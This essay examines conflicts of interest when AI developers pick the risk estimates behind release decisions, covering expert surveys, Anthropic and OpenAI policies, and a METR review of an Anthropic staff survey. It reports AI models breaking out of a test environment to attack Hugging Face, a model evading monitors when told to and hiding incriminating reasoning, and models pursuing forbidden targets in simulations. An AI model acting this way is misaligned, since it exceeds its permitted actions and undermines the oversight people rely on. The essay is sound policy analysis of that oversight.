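# Conflicts of interest when AI developers choose the risk estimates behind release decisions

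## How the choice of estimates can settle a release decision

Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, release stronger AI models several times a year. Before each release, someone has to judge whether the new model could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping a terrorist group make a pathogen or by escaping its operators' control. No AI model has yet caused a disaster on that scale, so there is no accident record for calculating the odds. The judgment rests on the opinions of informed people, who disagree enormously. The company that built the model currently makes most of the decisions about whose opinions to rely on.

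A risk estimate is a judgment, in numbers or in words, of how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe. The pool of estimates is the set of estimates that a decision-maker allows to count. A tolerance limit is the level of estimated risk above which a model may not be released. The release decision is the decision to deploy the model, either to the public or inside the company, where staff may use it for the company's own research. "Catastrophe" has no agreed threshold. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, had in mind harms such as several million deaths, while Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, set the minimum at tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

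Buhl and colleagues describe how a release decision could run if AI companies used safety cases, as the nuclear power and aviation industries do. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer writes it, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and then it goes to the decision-maker, perhaps the board of directors or a regulator. In their sketch, the risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

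The policies that developers had published by then instead set thresholds at dangerous abilities that would call for extra safeguards. These thresholds still rely on a risk estimate, but a less visible one, because someone has to judge that a model below the threshold is unlikely to do great harm. Buhl and colleagues want developers to argue for that judgment openly. Where the estimate has to come from people, Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend the Delphi technique, which collects and collates experts' forecasts, anonymously if necessary. The technique does not determine which experts to consult.

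### Why the estimates lie so far apart

The best-known measurement of the disagreement comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. The participants were 89 experts on various threats to humanity and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions up to about two years ahead. The institute offered rewards both for accuracy and for persuading others. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reported the median estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, meaning one that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters' median was 0.01% by 2030, and the AI experts' was 0.35%. The figures were 0.73% and 5% by 2050, and 2.13% and 12% by 2100.

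The two groups' estimates differed by a factor of about six for 2100 and thirty-five for 2030. This is awkward for release decisions, which concern the next few months or years, because the proportional gap was largest for the nearest date.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither side had materially moved the other. The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a smaller and more intensive format, with eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were not, and described it in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. Over eight weeks in 2023, the median participant spent 80 hours on the project in the skeptical group and 31 hours in the concerned group. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell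 from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

Both groups expected powerful AI before 2100, but they disagreed about how long it would take AI to go far beyond human ability, how often AI systems would develop goals that endanger people, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Misunderstanding was not the main cause, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The disagreements rested on different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group began from the many species that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived, and it put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. Evidence due by 2030 would not settle the disagreement, because answering one of the most informative questions the participants could find was expected to close only about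 5% of the gap.

Track records don't show whom to believe either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well on the 38 short-term questions that had answers by mid-2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the newest comparable figures, from a survey in May and June 2026. The survey again asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, but it split the question by how fast AI advances up to 2030. With slow progress, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. With rapid progress, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. The same group's estimate for 2030 therefore differs more than twelvefold depending on the assumed pace of progress.

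Superforecasters are also no longer the more reassuring group on every question. In the same survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a much smaller event, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster put the probability at 70%, the median expert at 62% and the public at 35%. Nor do superforecasters still expect slower progress than experts. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that they expect AI to handle eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than experts expect.

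The definition of "catastrophe" matters at least as much as the choice of group. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a Delphi study of 272 experts, defined it as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible damage. Under that definition, the experts gave each of 18 kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. A good part of the gap between these estimates and the 1% or less cited above must come from the difference in definitions.

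### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a developer has set its tolerance limit at 0.1% and asks five people how likely a new model is to contribute to a catastrophe over the coming year. They answer 0.01%, 0.02%, 0.05%, 0.2% and 2%. The highest answer is 200 times the lowest, which is close to the gap between the two groups in the 2023 debates.

The developer then needs a rule for combining the five estimates into one number to compare with the limit. It could use the highest estimate (a worst-case rule), the mean, or the median. The table shows the result of each rule for the original pool and for three altered ones.

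| Pool of estimates | Worst-case rule | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 2%: fails | 0.456%: fails | 0.05%: passes |
| Without the 2% | 0.2%: fails | 0.07%: passes | 0.035%: passes |
| Without the 2% and the 0.2% | 0.05%: passes | 0.027%: passes | 0.02%: passes |
| All five plus a new estimate of 1% | 2%: fails | 0.547%: fails | 0.125%: fails |

The same five answers lead to release under the median, but not under the mean or the worst-case rule. Dropping one person reverses the result under the mean, and dropping two reverses it under the worst-case rule. Inviting one more worried person reverses it under the median. Forecasters sometimes use the geometric mean instead (multiply the five numbers and take the fifth root), which gives about 0.083% for the original pool, low enough for release.

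There is a reasonable case for each rule. If all five people are equally likely to be right, the overall chance of a catastrophe is the mean, 0.456%. Someone who suspects the person who answered 2% misread the question will prefer the median, because it does not depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. Someone who thinks a wrong release would be far worse than a wrong delay has a reason to use the highest estimate.

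But each rule also gives whoever assembles the pool a different way to influence the result. Under the worst-case rule, a single high estimate can stop a release, so it is tempting to leave out the person who would give it. Under the mean, five estimates can total at most 0.5%, and the 2% answer alone is four times that. The developer could drop that answer or dilute it by adding twenty respondents who each say 0.01%, which would pull the mean down to 0.099%, just under the limit. The median depends on how many estimates fall on each side of the limit, so the result is mostly determined by who is invited.

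This can happen even when every estimate is honest. Similarly, a bond issuer that collects several honest credit ratings and uses only the best one ends up with a flattering rating.

### The five choices

Whoever runs such an exercise makes five choices, each of which can move the result.

1. Whom to ask. In the 2022 tournament about 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI catastrophe.
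2. What to ask. When the institute asked members of the public for odds ("1 in X") and showed them examples of rare events, their estimates of human extinction came out about a million times lower than when it asked for percentages.
3. Which answers to question or discount. The tournament participants who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower risk figures, so an organiser who counted only them would have reported a lower risk.
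4. How to combine them. In the invented case the median passes and the mean fails.
5. What to publish. The developer in that case could print "0.05%" and never mention that one of the five people said 2%.

The tournament figures in the first three items come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the discussion beneath it. They describe a research project, and nobody's product depended on the outcome, but recruitment can shape a result without anyone intending it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and members of the effective altruism community had referred the "concerned" experts for the 2023 debates. That was a sensible way to find worried experts for a study of disagreement, but it would be a strange way to fill a pool meant to represent expert opinion. The skeptical group, which had nine superforecasters and two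 experts, would also be a strange pool for that purpose.

A risk estimate can be slanted even if there was a good reason for each choice behind it. An organiser who sees the early answers can find a defensible reason to change the question, query an outlier or invite more people, and can stop looking for reasons once they are comfortable with the estimate. Fixing the choices before the answers arrive would remove some of that freedom, but the same person would still make the first and biggest choice, whom to ask.

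### What a conflict of interest is

In the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009), a committee of the Institute of Medicine defined a conflict of interest as a situation that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence a person's or institution's judgment about a primary one. The primary interest is the patient's welfare for a doctor, and public safety for a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release. Secondary interests include promotion, recognition and favours to friends or colleagues, as well as money.

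Most secondary interests are legitimate, and some are desirable. The committee saw nothing wrong with a company wanting to earn a return. It explained that policies focus on money because money is easier to measure and regulate than ambition or loyalty, not because it necessarily corrupts people more. Even small gifts can sway a person's decision without the person noticing.

A conflict of interest exists under this definition whether or not the secondary interest has changed any decision. Saying that AI developers have a conflict when they choose their own risk estimates therefore does not imply that they chose any of them improperly.

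People told they have a conflict of interest often reply that money would never influence them, or that critics should judge the decision on its merits. The National Academies committee answered the first reply by noting that outsiders can rarely establish a motive and that trying to do so would be intrusive. Its answer to the second was that many of the people affected cannot assess the merits, and those who can may only be able to do so after the damage has occurred.

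That last point applies especially to small probabilities of very large harms. Suppose the developer in the invented case releases its model and no such harm occurs that year. This does little to show that the respondent who estimated 0.05% was right, because a true risk of 2% would produce the same result 98 times out of 100. It therefore takes a long time for experience to expose a slanted pool, and the event that exposes it may be a catastrophe.

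### What developers stand to gain and lose

The most obvious secondary interest is revenue. A model that a company doesn't release earns nothing from customers, but the company still has to pay for the computers that trained it. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, the Oxford management professor Gerry Tsoukalas told Newsweek that the company had only just begun to make an operating profit, on thin margins, and had committed to spending hundreds of billions on computing power (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*).

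Competition makes this worse, because a delay at one company gives another an opening. Koessler and Schuett listed competitive pressure to cut corners on safety among the particularly important sources of catastrophic risk. The rivalry extends to the stock market. Palazzolo noted in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* that Anthropic had beaten its archrival OpenAI to a listing. A long delay to its best model would come at a bad time for a company that still hopes to list.

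The people who make the decision, and the colleagues they might ask for an estimate, also have personal wealth at stake. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion. Cameron reports that its employees held about 1.8 billion stock options, at an average price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other equity awards. At the offer price these were worth close to a quarter of a trillion dollars, and each of the seven founders had a fortune of more than $20 billion. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, gives the staff total as $232 billion for roughly 5,300 employees. That is an average of about $44 million each, although early employees hold far more than recent ones. Each one-dollar change in the share price changes the value of these holdings by about $2.9 billion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here's who's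 getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*, reports that large investors, including Amazon and Google, gained too.

So an employee who estimates the risk of the next model usually has a financial stake in the answer. But other interests favour caution, so this stake alone does not show which way the employee will lean. A disaster traced to one company's model would bring lawsuits, drive customers away and probably wipe out much of the company's share value. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and listed the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks to its business. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, as the "PBC" in its name on its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) indicates, so its directors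 must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. Many people who work on these models also fear a catastrophe for its own sake, and they and their families would have to live through it too.

These restraints are real, but they probably do not cancel the incentive to release. Revenue from a new model arrives within weeks and goes to the company, while a catastrophe is unlikely in any one year and most of the harm would fall on people who own no shares. Liability only partly corrects this imbalance, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it has.

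## Leaving the choice with the developer: current rules and the case for them

Despite these incentives, the leading developers judge the catastrophic risks of their own models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) have each published a policy on who does this work. The policies differ in who can object and who must be told about a decision, but all three companies leave both the risk estimate and the release decision to their own staff and directors.

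### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, requires the company to publish risk reports, which are written assessments of its models' catastrophic risks. These are due every three to six months, regardless of when models are released. If Anthropic releases a model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis only if it judges the model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly.

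Each report goes through four steps.

1. Anthropic's own subject experts assess the risks and write a draft.
2. The company collects criticism from other staff, and usually also from outsiders it trusts.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff in charge of carrying out the policy, read the draft and the criticism. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any development or release that depends on it can go ahead.
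4. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors.

So the board and the Trust normally hear of the decision after the executives have made it. They have to approve a report only when "marginal risk" plays a major role in the case for going ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger, given the risks that other companies' models pose anyway. An extra check makes sense because almost any company could use this argument to excuse almost any release. But the policy contains no test of what counts as a major role. That question would presumably fall to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the judgment calls about how to interpret the policy and is one of the two people whose decision the check constrains.

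The policy sets no numerical limit on tolerable risk. Instead, Anthropic explains in each report whether it believes the benefits justify the risks. In version 3.0, released in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to bring the absolute risk from its models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now recommends that stricter standard for the whole industry and hopes to promote it, but says it "cannot commit to following" it on its own.

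Much of the evidence the two executives receive is a matter of opinion. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that ruling this out took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". That month's risk report drew partly on a survey of the company's own staff.

Employees are the main check on the executives. At least 200 of them receive the full report, and the rest of the regular staff get a version with few redactions. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic has promised not to use contracts to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether it reached the right conclusions. Anthropic must get a full outside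 review of a report, by people with no financial interest in the company, only if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The Trust can also ask for a review at any time.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its main safety document because its models were approaching or reaching the most dangerous levels the document describes, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On September 28, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. Its definition of the highest level of hacking ability in September matched the April 2025 version almost word for word.

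That version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A model reaches the "High" level in an area if it significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It reaches "Critical" if it creates an unprecedented danger.

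Before a release, staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders. The group decides whether the model has reached either level. It can ask for a deeper study first, which may include work by outside testers. If the model has reached one, staff write a second report on the safeguards and the risk that would remain with them in place. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or call for stronger safeguards or a more limited release. OpenAI instructs the group to keep its requests as targeted and undisruptive as possible while still reducing the risk.

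The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. The chief executive can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The same leadership appoints the group's chair and members, who serve for one year and can be reappointed. A member who keeps producing unwelcome estimates could therefore lose the seat within a year without being dismissed. A committee of the board can demand information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them, though the directors would depend heavily on reports from the executives they were checking.

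Google DeepMind followed a similar pattern in the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework. When a model reached one of the framework's danger thresholds, staff wrote a safety case, and an internal governance body had to find it adequate before public release.

The table sets the procedures at Anthropic and OpenAI against the five choices that can move a risk estimate.

| Choice | Anthropic | OpenAI |
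|---|---|---|
| Whom to ask | Its own experts and other staff, and usually some outsiders it trusts | An advisory group that the leadership appoints; the group may consult outside experts |
| What to ask | The company sets the criteria for which threats to assess | The advisory group approves the list of threats |
| Which answers to question or discount | The drafting experts, then the two executives | The advisory group, then the chief executive |
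| How to combine them | No fixed rule | No fixed rule; a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence |
| What to publish | A public version that notes each redaction | Results and reasoning, which the company may shorten or redact |

The fourth row matters because the choice between the median and the mean decided the release in the invented case. Neither company has committed in advance to using the median, the mean or the most worried expert's estimate, so executives at both can choose after they have seen the experts' answers.

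### What the law leaves to the developer

Two sets of rules most directly address who judges the risk. Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has applied to the largest developers since January 2026.

Developers that signed the EU Code in its original 2025 form define their own risk levels, set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and decide whether a model meets those criteria. They must also have independent outsiders test the model, unless it is about as safe as one they have already assessed or they searched for qualified testers and found none. Even after outside testing, the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

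SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. It requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they assess catastrophic risk and their approach to using outside assessors. They do not need the state's approval for their risk estimates or releases. But they must follow the framework they publish, and California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which gives developers a reason to make only modest promises.

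OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with both sets of rules, shows roughly how much discretion they leave it. The definition of serious harm is much broader than in the company's own policy and includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of such harms, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and records its reasons. It "may" ask outside experts for input. For more on who decides, the document refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework that gives the chief executive the final say.

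OpenAI says it uses this freedom with some caution. It adds safety margins, and it has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. These practices are sensible, but the company decides how wide the margins are.

### The case for this arrangement

Inside knowledge is probably the best reason to leave the estimate with the developer. OpenAI, for example, tests what a determined attacker could get out of a model by using a version that customers cannot access. This version almost never refuses dangerous requests, and OpenAI runs it at its most powerful settings with the best available tools.

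People who know what went into a model's training are well placed to notice problems such as contamination, where the model has seen a test's answers in training, and to fix them quickly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives an example from the tests of Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The staff worried that contamination had inflated the score, so they built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, and in the process found and used two previously unknown flaws.

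But inside knowledge has limits, and the people with the most access to OpenAI's models misjudged where the danger lay. In 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts much of the world's openly available AI software. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the breakout went on for months before anyone caught it. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools.

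A developer also has no special insight into many of the questions that estimates of catastrophic risk depend on. For example, the forecasters in the 2023 debates could not have learned from a model's internals how well society would respond to dangerous AI.

Developers can also act faster than outsiders. Under the monitoring system that OpenAI set up after the breakout, staff have 30 minutes to establish that a top-priority alert is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. No outside panel could work at that pace. Release decisions are much less urgent. Anthropic asks reviewers of its risk reports to comment within 30 days, and a wait that long would cost the company revenue but rarely put anyone in danger.

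The need for speed mostly supports letting developers stop on their own authority, and is a weaker reason to let them go ahead. But a delay can leave the public less protected if an equally capable model is about to reach attackers from somewhere else. OpenAI argued in August that models with strong hacking abilities should help defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers do.

Developers also have good reasons for secrecy. A detailed account of how a model could help someone make a biological weapon might itself help that person, and a full description of the training methods would be valuable to competitors. In July, Anthropic even stopped sending completely unredacted reports to all its regular staff and began requiring only that at least 200 people see them. It explained that some information is important for judging the risk but too sensitive to spread through a growing company.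 This is a fair reason to limit the number of readers, but some of them could come from outside the company. Anthropic's own rules allow outside reviewers to see nearly everything if they keep it confidential.

Another argument for leaving the choice with the developer is accountability. If the chief executive decides, everyone knows whom to blame for a bad decision. If an outside assessor approves the release, the company could claim that it did what was asked, and the assessor could claim that it relied on what the company told it. This argument works well where mistakes come to light, but mistakes about the risk of rare catastrophes mostly don't, so the chief executive would gain from many bad decisions and answer for very few.

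The most practical of these arguments is that there are too few outside assessors. Anthropic wrote that "there are no well-established organizations or procedures" for reviewing its risk reports and that it treats outside review as an experiment. OpenAI likewise promised outside testing only where good testers were available. Anyone who wants to take the judgment away from developers today has to name someone who would do it better. But the shortage should ease as more people do the work, and developers influence how fast that happens, because assessors can hardly gain experience without access to the developers' models.

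Anthropic's reason for loosening its own policy is also an argument for leaving developers some discretion. If one careful company stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose the chance to do safety research on the strongest models. A strict limit on only one company could therefore make the world more dangerous.

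Developers could easily overuse this argument, since each can see itself as the careful one. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it fears has not yet arisen. OpenAI reserved a similar right, on stricter terms, to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It would have to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and conclude that the overall risk would not meaningfully rise.

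The argument is also weak against a rule that binds every developer at once. Anthropic, one of the main users of the current arrangement, accepts this and defends the arrangement only as the best option for now. It wrote that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed legislation that would require outside testing.

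### Restraint in practice

Developers held back on releases several times in the second half of 2026, despite the argument that their incentives will make them lean towards release. The fullest example is OpenAI's handling of Astra.

After the Hugging Face breakout, OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. On August 7 it concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It tightened its controls, which it said came at "great cost and delays to frontier research". The extra monitoring alone took about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered. On September 1 the company confirmed that Astra was its first model at the Critical level. In tests led by experts, the model had broken into a well-protected web browser and run commands on the host computer.

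This is good evidence against the idea that developers always bias their judgments in their own favour. OpenAI applied the Critical label to its own model, although doing so brought the company expense and unwelcome attention. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports some awkward findings, including that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try, and that it was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning.

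But OpenAI also defined the Critical level, chose the safeguards and judged them sufficient. It released Astra on September 3, two days after announcing the label. The results it gave in support mostly compared Astra with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, with the usual safeguards switched off, Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

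These are large improvements, but an outsider can't judge from them whether the remaining risk is low enough. The company requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but has not attached a number to that standard, so someone who thinks 91.5% is too low, even with further layers of protection behind it, has no published limit to cite.

The 2025 framework also seems to have had a stricter rule than OpenAI followed. OpenAI was to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified good enough safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August it stopped much of its work on Astra but continued some under tighter controls. It restarted the large training run on August 28, four days before it confirmed the label, and released the model while still working on its new rules.

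OpenAI could reasonably reply that it had specified the safeguards by the time it confirmed the label, and that the update was expected, not promised. But OpenAI also chose when to confirm the label, and nobody outside the company had the authority to decide whether the halt should have started earlier or lasted longer.

Later that month OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to balance this against the danger of unauthorized behaviour. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment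 (making models behave as intended). He said no incident had prompted the delay.

Some of this restraint came under outside pressure. OpenAI announced the GPT-6.1 delay a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the Trump administration had asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 customer by customer because of security concerns. It is hard to know how much a developer would hold back without government scrutiny.

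A developer that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it chooses, and it can change the policy that called for the pause. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Many of the changes were small, and one strengthened outside review by letting the Trust request it. But the February rewrite removed the company's most demanding promise, and it needed only the approval of Anthropic's board.

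Counting pauses also misses the models that a developer released but that a broader pool of estimates would have stopped. Outsiders don't hear about these models, as they do about the ones held back, because nobody assembled the broader pool. The cases from 2026 show that developers are sometimes willing to accept the downsides of a delay, but not how often a delay was warranted and did not happen.

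### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

Developers also decide which employees work on the estimates. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to TNW's summary of the report, this happened at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face breakout. Senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risk and for cybersecurity. OpenAI described the change as streamlining ahead of a planned stock market listing.

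OpenAI disputes this account. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW, which added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Both sides agree that different senior people are now responsible for the different risks. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team since February, stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

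Splitting the work up places specialists with the engineers, where they may spot problems sooner, and avoids relying on a central team that can file warnings and forget them. But it may also leave no single team with a view of all the risks. Jan Leike, who led an earlier OpenAI safety team and left in 2024, told the Financial Times that the company was neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products".

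TNW overstated the old team's formal role when it argued that the team had owned the decision about whether a model was too dangerous. Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group made the recommendation and the chief executive decided. The reorganisation matters more for the evidence they receive. According to TNW, the people who now assess the risks work inside the teams that ship the products, while OpenAI said they report to the head of safety. This difference matters more for a conflict of interest than whether the word "disbanded" was fair, because someone whose manager needs the product to ship has more to lose from a high risk estimate than someone whose manager is responsible for safety. OpenAI could choose either structure without asking anyone outside the company.

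## A case in detail: the staff survey behind Anthropic's February 2026 risk report

Outsiders rarely see how a developer turns its employees' opinions into a risk estimate. They can see much of that process in one case, a survey of 16 Anthropic employees from early 2026. Anthropic published the main answers, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, later read the questions and reviewed Anthropic's conclusion.

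Anthropic surveyed its staff on whether Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026, could automate AI research. If models could do most of that work, each generation could help build the next one faster, and safety methods might not keep up. Anthropic's policy at the time set the danger threshold at a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company.

### Why so much rested on 16 people

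Anthropic had previously relied largely on automated tests. These were easier than the real job, so a model that failed them clearly couldn't do it. But Opus 4.6 passed most of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the release, describes one test in which the model had to make a piece of code run faster. With an experimental setup it achieved a 427-fold speedup, and Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to reach 300-fold. On a set of small research projects the model scored 0.612. Only a score below 0.6 would have made Anthropic confident that the model fell short of the threshold.

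The tests were short and well defined, unlike much of a researcher's work, so passing them did not prove that the model could do the job. But the passing results left Anthropic without a measurement to rely on. The company called its case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and based it mainly on the survey.

Little about the release itself depended on the answer. A model over the threshold needed a certain standard of security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic decided to write such a case anyway because it was unsure how close the model was to the threshold. So it had less to gain from a low estimate here than developers often have.

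The survey then became the main support for a much broader claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The argument ran roughly as follows.

1. No participant thought that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.
2. The model was therefore not close to automating all of Anthropic's AI research.
3. AI research is an early proxy for other fields, so the model was not close to automating those either.
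4. The risk of a catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low.

### The people and the questions

In earlier surveys Anthropic had concentrated on the heaviest users of its models. This time it deliberately included people from general research and from infrastructure and maintenance. It had good reason to, since heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate. But as Anthropic acknowledged, it is hard to judge a model without a lot of experience using it. The new group's median estimate was that Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity, which Anthropic described as more modest than the earlier results. Part of that difference may just reflect the change in who was surveyed.

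The most important question was whether the model could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model work through a task in many steps). According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 45% had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at one in a million, so the result would have looked just as reassuring if all 16 had thought the chance was 40%.

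The question asked about the chance that a model can do a job, which is different from the chance that it contributes to a catastrophe. Still, its lowest answer covered everything up to 50%, so it's hard to conclude from the responses that the risk is "very low". METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write in any percentage.

METR also had doubts about the wording. Anthropic had named the survey after the safety level it was trying to rule out. The introduction was even-handed enough, since Anthropic told staff there that their answers would be one of the main inputs on "ruling out or in" that level. But the heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so respondents could see what answer the company expected. METR thought this might have led them to understate what the model could do, though it rated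 the problem as minor.

### The five who gave a higher answer

Eleven of the 16 ticked "unlikely". Three thought the model could probably replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements, and two thought it already could. Nearly a third of the group thus gave answers that were unwelcome to the company, so the framing can't have been overwhelming.

Anthropic then contacted those five people and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic had reason to check, because several of the five had given inconsistent answers. For example, some had said the model was unlikely to manage week-long tasks even with human help.

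But Anthropic didn't go back to the eleven who had ticked "unlikely". Some of them may also have misread the question, or might have changed their minds after a conversation. If a company questions only the high answers, the number of worried people can only fall.

METR pointed out that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think the follow-ups put strong pressure on anyone, but it had received only summaries of them. It also rated this problem as minor.

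The follow-ups also removed the need to decide how to combine the answers. Under a majority rule, the first answers would have put the model below the threshold, and under a worst-case rule, above it. After the follow-ups, both rules put it below. Anthropic had set no cut-off in advance. It said only that if a model had crossed the threshold, it would expect many people, across most or all kinds of work, to say yes. Five yeses out of 16 probably falls short of that, so Anthropic could have let the first answers stand and still reached the same conclusion.

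Instead, the risk report said that "none of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." This was inaccurate because one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may well be true, but it makes the response a missing answer, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted it as a "no". According to METR, an accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer.

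The risk report also left out the word "modest" when it described the improvements staff had been asked to imagine. That made the result sound slightly stronger than it was, because a staff member could think that modest improvements wouldn't be enough but that large ones would. The report didn't give the original split of eleven, three and two either, though it referred readers to the section of the system card where Anthropic had published it.

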